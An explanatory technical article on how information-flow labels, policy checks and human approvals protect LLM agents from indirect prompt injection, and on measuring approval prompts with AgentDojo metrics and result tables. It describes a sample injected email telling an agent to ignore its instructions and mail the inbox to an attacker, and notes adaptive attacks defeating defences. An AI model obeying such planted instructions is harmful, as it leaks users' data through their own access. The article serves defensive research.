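# Measuring the cost of approvals in label-based AI agents: prompts, lost utility and residual leakage

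## Security labels, policy checks and approvals in AI agents

A label-based AI agent is a software assistant built on a large language model. It attaches security labels to all the data it handles and checks those labels against fixed rules before it acts. If an action would break a rule, the agent either stops or asks a person for permission. The method comes from information-flow control, a field of computer security that dates back to the 1970s and deals with controlling where data may travel inside a system. Each permission takes some of a person's attention and lets some data or outside influence past the rules. To measure these effects, one first has to know what the labels record, which actions the rules stop, and what changes when a person clicks "allow".

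### Agents and injected instructions

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent adds tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching a mailbox, booking a hotel or sending money. The model outputs a request for a tool call, ordinary software runs the call and appends the result to the conversation, and the model uses the updated conversation to generate its next output. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer. The model that chooses the calls is called the planning model.

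The weakness of this arrangement is that instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker with no access to an agent can therefore attack it by planting instructions in a web page or email it is likely to retrieve. They named this attack indirect prompt injection. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a typical case. A user, here called Ana, asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager, Ben. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to attacker@evil.com. If the model complies, it uses Ana's own access to leak her mail. In October 2026, Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported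 that the security company Barracuda had found real phishing emails built to manipulate both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

Developers can train models to disregard such text, or run classifiers that try to detect it, but these defences only make a successful attack less likely. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite adaptive attacks that got past a combination of two such defences every time. Developers therefore usually add human approval as a further safeguard. GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, runs read-only tool calls without asking and requests the user's approval for all others. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, predicted that users would learn to click "OK" to everything as fast as possible. Labels can reduce the number of approval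 requests, because a person then has to review only the calls that the rules cannot clear.

### Labels and the join

A label has a confidentiality part and an integrity part. The confidentiality part records who may read the data, either as a public/secret mark or as a set of permitted readers. For an email, Costa and colleagues take the sender and recipients as the permitted readers. The integrity part records how much the source can be trusted, usually as trusted or untrusted.

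When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the *join* of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that still respects both. Trusted joined with untrusted gives untrusted, and reader sets intersect. Suppose Ana's mailbox holds a note from a colleague, Carla, with the label (trusted, {Ana, Ben, Carla}), and a message from an outside supplier, Dmitri, with the label (untrusted, {Ana, Ben, Dmitri}). In the usual notation, where ⊔ stands for the join:

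(trusted, {Ana, Ben, Carla}) ⊔ (untrusted, {Ana, Ben, Dmitri}) = (untrusted, {Ana, Ben})

A summary of the two emails therefore counts as untrusted, and only Ana and Ben may read it. More recent systems keep this rule. *APPA* (2026), for example, intersects the reader sets and takes the lower of the two trust levels.

The same operation gives the *context label*, the combined label of everything the planning model has seen so far. Whatever the model outputs inherits that label. This is cautious, since an output may not depend on most of that text, but there is no exact way to trace which inputs shaped a language model's output. Some researchers identify the influential inputs, regenerate the answer from those alone and give it a less restrictive label. Costa and colleagues' framework could accommodate this, though they leave it out for simplicity. Joining never makes a label less restrictive,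 so once the text of Dmitri's email enters the conversation, the context is untrusted for every later step, including those unrelated to Dmitri.

### Two checks on one email

Before each tool call, a policy check written in fixed code compares the labels on the call and its arguments with the rule for that tool. The literature mostly uses two versions of this check. In the first, which Kolluri and colleagues call "trusted action", a call passes if the decision to make it arose in a trusted context, and so did any argument that the rule singles out, such as the recipient. The second, "permitted flow", applies to tools that send data out. A call send(R, d), which sends data d to recipients R, passes if everyone in R may read d.

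The first check suits *consequential actions*, meaning tool calls with effects that matter for security, such as payments. For a tool that sends data, the policy designer must decide whether passing one check is enough. The table shows four emails that Ana's agent might try to send. Erik is a contractor who did not receive Carla's note.

| Proposed email | Trusted action | Permitted flow | If either check suffices | If both must pass |
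|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla's note to Ben, with only trusted data in context | passes | passes | sent | sent |
| Carla's note to Erik at Ana's request, with only trusted data in context | passes | fails | sent | stopped |
| Summary to Ben, after the model has read Dmitri's email | fails | passes | sent | stopped |
| Top email to the attacker, after the model has read Dmitri's email | fails | fails | stopped | stopped |

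Kolluri and colleagues use the "either" rule for tools that send data. The second row is allowed because nothing untrusted has influenced the decision, so the release reflects what Ana asked for. The third row is riskier than it seems. Text hidden in Dmitri's email could still cause the agent to send Ben a false summary, and the check would pass because it limits who can read the data but doesn't verify the content. Requiring both checks prevents this but also blocks a lot of legitimate work, including the summary Ana wanted.

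### Hiding data from the planning model

Much of that legitimate work can go ahead if the planning model never receives the untrusted text. The idea goes back to Willison's 2023 proposal, which pairs a privileged model that can call tools with a quarantined model that cannot. Ordinary software between them stores untrusted text in variables and gives the privileged model only the variable names.

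FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built on this idea, handles Ana's request by first fetching the emails. The software puts any field whose label would make the context more restrictive into a variable and leaves the rest visible. The planning model calls the quarantined model to summarise the hidden fields, and the summary goes into a new variable. The planning model then calls the email tool with Ben as the recipient and the variable's name as the body, and the software fills in the text. The trusted-action check passes even though the body is untrusted, because the decisions to send the email and to send it to Ben were both made in a trusted context. The summary remains untrusted. *SPA* (2026) explains that, in a similar design, the quarantined model's output inherits the labels of its inputs, so nobody can use that model to "launder" an attacker's text. An injected line can still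 spoil the summary or leave it empty, but it cannot change the recipient.

Hiding text in a variable stops working when the next step depends on what the text contains. If Ana asks the agent to check her mailbox for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, the planning model needs to be told whether there is one. In FIDES, the quarantined model can answer in a fixed format such as yes or no, and a policy may allow that one untrusted bit into the context on the grounds that a yes or no is hard to use for an attack. Alternatively, the planning model can open the variable and read all of it, which makes the context untrusted from then on. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, is stricter. Willison describes it as turning the user's command into steps in a Python-like language and checking each step's inputs and outputs. Kolluri and colleagues note that its plan cannot depend on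 what the tools return along the way.

### What the checks take for granted

These systems share a threat model, which states what the attacker can do and which parts of the system are trusted. In the version Costa and colleagues use, the attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls. The user, the system's own instructions, the tool descriptions and the models are trusted, meaning that nobody is assumed to have sabotaged them, but the models can still make mistakes or be misled by injected text. *APPA* is more pessimistic and assumes that the model may propose any tool call, which adds little difficulty where fixed code checks every call anyway. The threat model excludes malicious users and tools whose descriptions hide attacks. It also excludes plain errors, so if the planning model misinterprets Ana's request and emails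 the wrong Ben, the label checks may not stop it.

Even within these limits, the guarantee leaves out some leaks that matter for measurement. FIDES enforces explicit secrecy, which rules out directly copying secret data to places an attacker can see. It does not cover what an attacker can infer from timing, message length, or the choice and order of tool calls when these depend on secret data. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stronger property would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has read something secret.

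### Approval, endorsement and declassification

When a check fails, a person can let the work continue in one of three ways. An *approval* permits a single tool call. It changes no labels, so the next call that fails its check needs another approval. An *endorsement* relabels untrusted data as trusted. The planning model can then read the data without its context becoming untrusted, and every later action may depend on that data. *Declassification* is the equivalent for confidentiality, and releases data to someone who would not be allowed to see it under its current label.

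Kolluri and colleagues compare approving individual actions with endorsing data, using the example of a harmless but untrusted email that contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, the person has to approve ten calls. Endorsing the email first reduces this to one prompt, but the person then accepts in advance whatever the email leads the agent to do, including anything caused by hidden lines, instead of being able to inspect each action before approving it. Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, chooses between the two routes and can skip endorsement when it expects no consequential action to follow.

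Prudentia leaves out declassification by relabelling. Its designers argue that whether a secret may go to a given person depends heavily on the occasion, and that approving the individual call captures this better than a blanket change of label. In practice, approval and declassification overlap, because a person who approves an email that failed the permitted-flow check has declassified its contents for that recipient. A declassification can also be very narrow. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a release that works once, for one sender, one destination and one exact payload, and only while the policy and the source data remain at the same version.

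How long a permission lasts is partly a design choice. An endorsement normally lasts as long as the agent keeps using the data. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that even an approval for a single call can become outdated before the call is completed, because a message can sit in a queue while the contact changes or the user withdraws consent. The paper also suggests reusing an approval for related calls while its conditions still hold, which would reduce the number of prompts but make each one cover more calls.

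### AgentDojo

Most of the published measurements come from AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for testing agents against prompt injection. It simulates four working environments, each with its own tools, data and tasks, and includes 97 user tasks in total. In a typical banking task, the agent has to pay a bill whose details are in a text file. Injection tasks define an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

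| Suite | User tasks | Injection tasks (2024) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messaging, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Each security test pairs one user task with one injection task from the same suite. The benchmark has since grown. Costa and colleagues count 36 injection tasks, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 pairs. The benchmark remains in regular use, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on all four suites.

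Each user task has a utility function, a short program that scores the run as pass or fail by inspecting the agent's answer and the state of the environment before and after. Each injection task has a security function that checks in the same way whether the attacker succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge. The functions produce three measures: benign utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present; utility under attack, the share of user and injection task pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects; and targeted attack success rate, the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

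These programs sometimes score attacks and tasks incorrectly. Costa and colleagues found that one Slack test records a successful attack as soon as the agent requests a certain tool, even when a policy check then blocks the call. They also saw an agent pass a travel task by guessing the right hotel without having seen the ratings. AgentDojo has no security labels, so anyone testing a label-based agent on it has to add them.

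### Why one number is not enough

AgentDojo's three metrics don't measure how often an agent interrupts a person. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would reject every harmful call, so no attack succeeds against any of the designs they compare, including a plain agent that asks before every consequential action. Under that assumption, the attack success rate is the same for a design that rarely asks and one that asks constantly. A design can also be safe because it gets little done. Costa and colleagues tested a GPT-4o agent that hid untrusted data in variables it could not inspect. They found no genuine injection that succeeded, with or without policy checks, but the agent completed 38.1% of the Slack tasks, compared with 93.3% for an unprotected agent.

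Counting approval prompts adds the missing measure of user effort, but it too can make a design look better than it is. Human-in-the-loop (HITL) load, the total number of approval prompts over the tasks an agent completes, falls if the agent fails the tasks that would have needed many prompts. TCR@k, the share of all tasks completed with at most k prompts each, corrects for that. Neither metric measures how much data or influence a single approval lets through, which requires a separate measure in bits. An agent that replaces ten narrow approvals with one broad endorsement therefore scores better on both. Fewer prompts are a clear improvement only if the agent also completes as many tasks and lets through no more data or influence than before. A single number can't rank two designs if one needs fewer prompts but leaks more.

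## Fixing labels, policies and the unit of count before measuring

The number of approval prompts depends on four decisions that each team makes before the first run: which data is untrusted, which tool calls need a check, what one prompt covers and how the simulated person answers. Two teams that decide differently can run the same agent on the same 97 AgentDojo tasks and correctly report very different numbers of prompts. These decisions differ between published papers.

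### Which data is untrusted

AgentDojo lacks integrity labels, so Costa and colleagues added them by marking a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's injection tasks targets it. Under this rule, a single attack placed in the body of an email makes every email body untrusted, including those from the user's coworkers.

They chose this rule to get a clear baseline, and it is easy to reproduce. But the labels depend on the list of attacks, which has grown since 2024. If a new injection task targets a field that nobody had attacked before, that field becomes untrusted in every task that reads it, and the same agent may need more prompts for the same work.

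Real systems often have more information about where data comes from. Mail servers can use DMARC, a standard for checking that an email comes from the domain it names, and attackers can't alter some system-generated timestamps. In one workspace task, the agent must find a password reset link. The mailbox holds two candidate emails, one from support@techservices.com and one from an aol.com address. FIDES failed this task because it could not distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. Authentication would help, but only together with a list of trusted senders, since the aol.com address may be genuine too.

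Some designs use trusted records to relabel data without asking anyone. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that checks a recipient against the user's contact book, or a software package's name against the user's instruction, and then treats the value as trusted. An attacker can make the check fail but can't get a value of their choosing through it. In *Trident* (2026), the account number on a caterer's invoice is untrusted, but the one on the company's vendor record is trusted and can therefore receive a payment. Each successful check avoids a prompt that would be included in another design's count.

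Coarser labels have the opposite effect. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives each AgentDojo tool one set of labels, so everything returned by reading the mailbox has the same status. Costa and colleagues label individual fields, but only one level deep, so a nested dictionary gets a single label. Field labels let an agent see the dates and amounts in a list of bank transactions while the untrusted subject lines stay out of its context. If the whole result had one label, the dates and amounts would be untrusted too.

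The default for unlabelled data matters at least as much. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which introduces the version of FIDES in the company's Agent Framework, warns that a tool counts as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. *Kairos* (2026) treats everything as untrusted and public unless its policy declares it trusted. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a command shell for agents that tracks labels, lets users set the default, and its example configuration makes an unlabelled file untrusted and readable only by the user. *APPA* gives unlabelled data an "unknown" status and resolves it only when a check needs the answer; if it can't, the check fails. Under Microsoft's default, missing labels both lower the prompt count and weaken security, so a low count from a partly labelled system is not good evidence that the system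 is secure or needs few approvals.

### Which calls go to a person

Costa and colleagues built their policies from the trusted-action and permitted-flow checks, with two changes. Their trusted-action check tests only whether the decision to make the call arose in a trusted context, regardless of the labels on the arguments. Their permitted-flow check also fails if an outgoing message contains an untrusted link, because links can carry data to an attacker's server. They assigned one of three policies to each of 27 tools. In their experiments, a failed check stopped the call. Kolluri and colleagues adopted the same policies but sent the failed calls to a person.

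| Policy | A person gets a prompt if | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive combination | both checks fail | 5: sending an email, a direct message or a channel message, creating a calendar event, appending to a file |
| Trusted action only | the context is untrusted | 21, including payments, bookings, deletions, password changes and file sharing |
| Restrictive combination | either check fails | 1: adding participants to a calendar event |

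Moving a tool from one row to another changes the count. In the earlier example, two more of the four emails would go to Ana for approval under the restrictive combination than under the permissive one.

The decision to ignore argument labels is less visible and may matter more. In the banking task with the bill in a text file, the quarantined model can extract the account number and the planning model can pass it on as a variable. The payment then goes through without a prompt because the decision to pay arose in a trusted context, even though someone could have changed the account number in the file. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require trusted arguments too. *Trident* checks the integrity of each argument, and under that rule an agent would have to find a trusted record of the payee or ask the user.

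Evaluators also disagree about calls that only fetch information. The trusted-action list includes tools that look up the user's details or download a file, though many coding assistants would run these tools without asking. Kim and colleagues treat every web request as outgoing data, even a request to read a page, because the address can contain a secret.

### What one prompt covers

Suppose the ten to-do items in the earlier email require four emails, three hotel bookings and three payments, all of which fail their checks. The number of prompts then depends on what the person is approving.

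| Unit | What one prompt permits | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Call | One tool call | 10 |
| Session-long grant | All further calls to one tool, with a single booking tool | 3 |
| Data item | Treating the email as trusted, whatever follows from it | 1 |
| Plan | The ten steps in a plan that the person has reviewed | 1 |

An endorsement and a plan each take a single prompt, but only the plan shows the person all ten actions in advance. The agent must read the email before writing the plan, so hidden text in the email may have shaped it.

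Approving individual calls is the narrowest option. In *APPA*, the approver may also be a fixed rule or a second language model, so an evaluator measuring human effort has to exclude decisions made by either. Kolluri and colleagues count an approval and an endorsement as one intervention each, so their totals combine permissions of very different breadth.

A single shell command can make many file changes. Kim and colleagues hold them all back and ask once about the whole set, because applying only some of them could leave the files inconsistent. For blocked web requests, each approval covers one pair of context label and destination, and lasts for one command. Compared with a loosely configured sandbox that asks whenever it can't guarantee safety, approvals per completed task fell by a factor of 5.8 on office-type tasks and 22.5 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The agent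 also completed fewer tasks, by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points. These ratios apply within that experiment and aren't comparable with Prudentia's counts on AgentDojo, where one approval never covers a batch of changes.

Commercial products mostly use longer-lasting permissions. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the most common type lets the user allow or refuse an action and keep that choice for the session or permanently. Each "always allow" expands what the agent may do and reduces the number of prompts. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists the rule for repeating a request among the main design choices in human approval.

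*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) measured how much stored permissions reduce the number of requests to the user. Its system, GAAP, asks the user whether a specific data item may go to a specific recipient, and the user can agree once or store the answer. Over 100 tasks, GAAP made 1.5 requests per task with stored permissions and 3.8 without. One early task needed 57 requests without them and 7 with them. The reduction probably depends on the test set, since 80 of the 100 tasks were variations of the other 20 and offered many chances to reuse an answer. The order of the tasks matters too, because a new user starts with no stored permissions and the first tasks produce most of the requests.

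Timing can also make a prompt useless. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a formal language for agents with labels. In this language, endorsing a value leaves it untrusted if the program reached that step because of untrusted data. If an agent asks for an endorsement at that point, the prompt should still be counted, even though the person's answer has no effect.

### Benign runs, attacked runs and the simulated person

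Published evaluations rarely have a real person answer the approval prompts. Kolluri and colleagues count prompts in runs without injected text and assume that the person approves every one. This assumption is reasonable when the agent completes a benign task, because the calls led to what the user wanted. But the count leaves out the extra prompts that an attack can cause when injected text leads the agent to propose calls that the person must read and refuse.

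Repeating the count with standard attacks might not reveal them. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that every model it evaluated resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks it tried, even without policy enforcement. With such models, an attacked run probably produces about as many prompts as a benign one and shows little about what a more determined attacker could do. Kim and colleagues avoid relying on the model's resistance by letting the attacker control everything the model outputs after the injection. They run that security test without approvals and count approvals in a separate setting.

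A simulated user who sometimes refuses needs a rule for when to refuse. AgentDojo does not provide one, because it does not specify which data a user would agree to share. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* therefore assumes that the user approves every disclosure on AgentDojo. For its own 20 tasks, it defines in advance whether each data item may be shared with each recipient.

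Refusals also affect what the agent does next. In FIDES, the planning model receives a message about the blocked call and can try another approach. In Flowsh, refusing a command's file changes discards all of them, including those that broke no rule, and the agent may then propose a new command that leads to another prompt. A count that assumes every prompt is approved leaves out these repeated attempts.

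### Which tasks need a prompt at all

Some tasks force an agent to read untrusted text before it can decide what to do, and others do not. Costa and colleagues turned this difference into a definition. Let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of action sequences that solve task t when the environment contains data d, leaving out queries to the model. The task is *data-independent* if some sequence works for every possible d in the set D of starting states:

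⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent, since the steps are the same whatever the emails contain. Summarising them first is still data-independent, but it needs a quarantined model to process the text. Ana's earlier request to add any meeting to her calendar is *data-dependent*, because the calls it requires depend on what is in her mailbox.

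Costa and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks by hand into these three categories and published the percentages for each suite. Multiplying the percentages by the suite sizes gives the following task counts. The last column is the share of tasks that are not data-dependent.

| Suite | Tasks | Data-independent | Data-independent with quarantined model | Data-dependent | Ceiling without prompts |
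|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 19 | 19 | 2 | 95% |
| Travel | 20 | 0 | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| Banking | 16 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 56% |
| Slack | 21 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 57% |
| Total | 97 | 26 | 51 | 20 | 79% |

(Their appendix also lists the task numbers, but it has one number too many for travel, banking and Slack, so the percentages are the safer source.)

An agent that completes every data-independent task and no data-dependent one scores 77 out of 97, or about 79%. This is roughly the most one can expect without approvals or typed releases (fixed-format answers such as yes or no). Kolluri and colleagues came fairly close, completing 72.7% of tasks without a prompt using GPT-5. The suites differ greatly, however, because Banking and Slack contain 16 of the 20 data-dependent tasks. Almost any competent design would therefore look autonomous if it were evaluated on workspace tasks alone.

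The ceiling assumes policies that ignore argument labels. If arguments had to be trusted, some of the 51 tasks in the middle category, such as paying the bill from the text file, would also need prompts. Typed releases would raise the ceiling but would let a little untrusted data influence the plan. Costa and colleagues left the fixed formats out of their AgentDojo runs because most tasks did not need them.

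Individual runs can also exceed the ceiling by luck. In one banking task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the trusted dates and amounts, but the untrusted subject line was in a variable. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without inspecting the subject line, which was the evidence the task was about. Because the context was still trusted, the policy allowed the change, and AgentDojo recorded a success. A coarser label on the transaction list would have blocked the same call. Evaluators should read the traces of data-dependent tasks that an agent completes without prompts before attributing the successes to the design.

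### Most published counts measure integrity decisions

Most published counts record how often a person has to let untrusted data influence an action. Far fewer record how often a person has to release a secret, largely because of the policies in FIDES and Prudentia. When the context is trusted, only one of the 27 tools, the one that adds participants to a calendar event, can produce a prompt because of confidentiality alone. The five tools under the permissive combination allow a call that fails the confidentiality check if it passes the trusted-action check, and the remaining 21 have no confidentiality check.

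The agents' designs also handle integrity more fully than confidentiality. FIDES moved data into variables only when the data's integrity label was more restrictive than the context's, so trusted secrets went straight to the planning model. Prudentia can request endorsement but not declassification. *Trident* uses only integrity labels and mentions confidentiality labels as a possible extension.

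GAAP is a rare exception, but it protects only confidentiality, not integrity. Of its 1.5 requests per task, only 0.8 concerned tool calls. The rest were for permission to show data to the language model's provider, which FIDES and Prudentia do not need because they trust the model. Kim and colleagues enforce both kinds of policy in their shell. An organisation that handles both hostile email and confidential files should expect more prompts in total than a count of integrity prompts suggests, but nobody has yet measured how many more on AgentDojo.

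### What an evaluation must state

A prompt count is reproducible only if the evaluation that contains it gives the following information:

- The benchmark version, with the number of user and injection tasks and any corrections to the scoring programs.
- The rule for assigning integrity and confidentiality labels, how finely it divides tool results, and the default for unlabelled data.
- The policy for each tool, including whether it checks arguments and how it combines the two checks.
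- Every way for data to pass a rule without a prompt, such as typed answers, automatic endorsement or approval by another model.
- What one prompt permits and for how long, with separate totals for approvals, endorsements and declassifications.
- Whether permissions carry over between tasks and, if so, the order of the tasks and the permissions in place at the start.
- Whether the runs contained attacks, which ones, how the simulated person answered, and what the agent could do after a refusal.
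- The model, the number of repeated runs, and whether the count includes tasks that the agent failed.
- The results for each task category and suite, with integrity and confidentiality prompts listed separately.

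## Counting approval prompts against tasks completed

Kolluri and colleagues proposed HITL load and TCR@k because earlier studies had compared agents on unequal terms. Those studies counted only the tasks a label-based agent completed without any approval, but set no limit on an unprotected agent's risky calls. Under those terms, with GPT-5 on AgentDojo, FIDES completes 57.1% of tasks and an unprotected agent completes 72.3%, so labels seem to lower the completion rate by 15 percentage points. But if the unprotected agent has to ask a person before every consequential action, it completes only 35.1% of tasks without a prompt, 22 points less than FIDES.

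### The definitions, worked through on five tasks

The tool calls an agent makes on a task form a *trace*, written τ. Each call has a label ℓ for the context in which the model chose it and a label ℓⱼ for each argument. The tool's policy sets limits on these labels, π for the context and πⱼ for each argument. With x ⊑ y meaning that x is no more restrictive than y, the number of calls in a trace that fail their policy check is:

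v(τ) = |{calls in τ : not (ℓ ⊑ π and ℓⱼ ⊑ πⱼ for every j)}|

If a tool call needs to pass only one of two checks, it counts toward v when it fails both. An agent without labels has no way to clear a consequential action, so its v is the number of consequential actions. For Prudentia, each endorsement also adds one to v.

Now take n tasks, t₁ to tₙ, and let ⟦tᵢ⟧ be the set of traces that complete task tᵢ. On AgentDojo, the utility functions decide whether a trace belongs to that set. If the agent produces trace τᵢ on task tᵢ, then:

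HITL load = Σ v(τᵢ), over all i with τᵢ ∈ ⟦tᵢ⟧

TCR@k = (1/n) × |{i : τᵢ ∈ ⟦tᵢ⟧ and v(τᵢ) ≤ k}|

TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes with no prompts at all. TCR@∞ is the ordinary completion rate, with no limit on prompts. Suppose Ana gives her agent five tasks:

| Task | Completed | Calls that fail their check (v) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward Carla's note to Ben | yes | 0 |
| Summarise Dmitri's emails and send Ben the summary | yes | 0 |
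| Read an invoice and pay it | yes | 1 |
| Make the three bookings listed in an email | yes | 3 |
| Find the cheapest hotel on a web page and book it | no (six attempts, all with the wrong dates) | 6 |

The HITL load is 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. The six calls on the hotel task don't count because the agent never completed it. Two of the five tasks needed no prompts, so TCR@0 is 40%. The invoice task needed one prompt, so TCR@1 is 60%. TCR@2 is also 60% because no task needed exactly two prompts. The bookings task needed three, so TCR@3 and TCR@∞ are both 80%.

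### Why only completed tasks count

The evaluator counts failed checks in the finished trace and assumes that a person would have approved every call, which is hard to defend when the agent fails the task. In most of the failed traces, Kolluri and colleagues saw the agent repeat calls that failed their checks without making progress, and they argue that a real user would have noticed and stopped it. Ana would probably have stopped the agent before it attempted six wrong hotel bookings, but she would have seen at least one of them, and HITL load counts none.

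Counting after the fact also affects TCR@0, because a task with a failed check in its trace does not count towards it, even though the agent might have found another way after a refusal. Kim and colleagues, four of whom also worked on Prudentia, ran their shell both with and without an approver. The agent completed 152 of 267 Terminal-Bench runs (56.9%) without a request when an approver was available, and 165 (61.8%) when there was none. These were separate runs, so part of the gap may be chance, but it suggests that TCR@0 can understate what an agent would manage on its own.

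### Recovering the load from the completion curve

The two metrics are closely linked. A completed task that needed three prompts is missing from TCR@0, TCR@1 and TCR@2 and present from TCR@3 onwards. It therefore lowers exactly three of the TCR@k values below TCR@∞, each by 1/n. Adding up all the gaps counts every prompt once:

HITL load = n × Σ (TCR@∞ − TCR@k), over k = 0, 1, 2, …

For Ana's tasks the gaps are 40, 20 and 20 percentage points, and 5 × 0.8 = 4, as before. The load is the area between the TCR@k curve and its final height, so a paper that publishes the whole curve has already published the load. The identity also provides a check on published figures. For the plain agent with OpenAI's o3-mini model, Kolluri and colleagues report a TCR@∞ of 62.5% and these values:

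| k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCR@k (%) | 24.3 | 54.4 | 59.6 | 61.9 | 62.5 |
| Gap to TCR@∞ (points) | 38.2 | 8.1 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 49.8 points, and 97 × 0.498 is about 48.3, while the reported load is 48.2. The difference comes from rounding. Five repetitions of 97 tasks make 485 runs, and the percentages correspond to 303 completed runs. Of these, 118 needed no prompts, 264 needed at most one, 289 at most two and 300 at most three. Subtracting each count from 303 and adding the results gives 185 + 39 + 14 + 3 = 241 prompts, or 48.2 per repetition.

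The published table stops at k = 4, so the sum is too low if any task needed more than five prompts, as in Prudentia's row for GPT-4o. The published values account for 114 prompts over the five repetitions, but the reported load of 23.8 per repetition implies 119. Only one completed run needed more than four prompts, so that run must have needed ten.

In Prudentia's row for GPT-5, the gaps add up to 8.8 points, which gives a load of about 8.5, but the reported load is 7.3. Prompts beyond k = 4 could only widen the discrepancy, and rounding is too small to explain it. The mean of five whole numbers must be a multiple of 0.2. Every load for the three older models is, but Prudentia's 7.3 and FIDES's 41.3 for GPT-5 are not. The two GPT-5 figures may therefore come from a different number of repetitions, or from incomplete ones. The discrepancy is too small to change the ranking, but it matters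 for anyone quoting an exact ratio.

### How Prudentia avoids prompts

FIDES does not give its planning model the policies that apply to the model's tools. The model can therefore make its context untrusted by opening a variable it does not need to read, and the problem appears only when a later payment fails its check. Prudentia keeps FIDES's labels and checks but changes the model's instructions and tools.

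Each tool description now states whether the tool is consequential, sends data out or is always allowed, and the model keeps track of its own context label, so it can predict which calls will fail. Before opening a variable, the model is supposed to call a planning tool, explain why it has to read the text itself and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. The tool only returns an acknowledgement. This step is meant to make the model consider alternatives, such as having the quarantined model extract the needed information.

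If the model still opens the variable, it chooses whether to request endorsement. Let m be the number of later calls that would fail in an untrusted context. Endorsement requires one prompt regardless of m, while opening the variable without it requires m prompts. In the to-do list example, m is ten, so endorsing the email replaces ten prompts with one. If m is zero, endorsement adds an unnecessary prompt. If m is one, both routes require one prompt, but approving the call is safer because the person sees the actual call.

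The model has to estimate m before it reads the text. If it opens the to-do email without endorsement, expecting only to summarise it, and then has to carry out the ten items, each call needs its own approval. This is because the model can't undo the change to its context. After opening one variable this way, Prudentia opens all the others too, since hiding them would no longer save any prompts. A poor estimate can't bypass a check, because fixed code decides when to ask a person.

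In one AgentDojo run, the user asked for a summary of one day's appointments and a password reset link from a recent email. The agent planned no consequential actions, so it opened the three appointment descriptions without requesting endorsement. When the quarantined model failed to extract the link, the agent opened the email too. It completed the task with no prompts, whereas requesting endorsement each time would have produced two. The link could still be unsafe, since it came from an untrusted email and the user may well click on it.

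### Results on AgentDojo

Kolluri and colleagues compared four designs under the same policies. Basic is a plain agent that asks for approval before every consequential action. Basic-IFC adds labels and asks only when a check fails. FIDES also hides untrusted data in variables, and Prudentia adds the planning described above. The figures are means over five repetitions. The last column is the load divided by the average number of completed tasks.

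| Model | Design | TCR@∞ (%) | TCR@0 (%) | TCR@1 (%) | HITL load | Prompts per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 72.2 | 28.0 | 63.1 | 59.4 | 0.85 |
| | Basic-IFC | 72.2 | 38.4 | 66.6 | 39.4 | 0.56 |
| | FIDES | 56.3 | 50.3 | 54.6 | 7.8 | 0.14 |
| | Prudentia | 61.4 | 42.5 | 58.4 | 23.8 | 0.40 |
| o3-mini | Basic | 62.5 | 24.3 | 54.4 | 48.2 | 0.80 |
| | Basic-IFC | 62.5 | 35.5 | 58.8 | 32.4 | 0.53 |
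| | FIDES | 64.3 | 50.1 | 60.8 | 18.8 | 0.30 |
| | Prudentia | 69.8 | 59.1 | 66.1 | 16.4 | 0.24 |
| o4-mini | Basic | 70.1 | 32.8 | 62.9 | 48.6 | 0.71 |
| | Basic-IFC | 70.1 | 42.5 | 66.0 | 34.6 | 0.51 |
| | FIDES | 75.7 | 53.2 | 68.5 | 36.8 | 0.50 |
| | Prudentia | 73.2 | 59.4 | 70.3 | 19.2 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 72.3 | 35.1 | 63.2 | 52.0 | 0.74 |
| | Basic-IFC | 72.3 | 43.4 | 66.2 | 40.4 | 0.58 |
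| | FIDES | 78.9 | 57.1 | 72.7 | 41.3 | 0.54 |
| | Prudentia | 80.0 | 72.7 | 79.5 | 7.3 | 0.09 |

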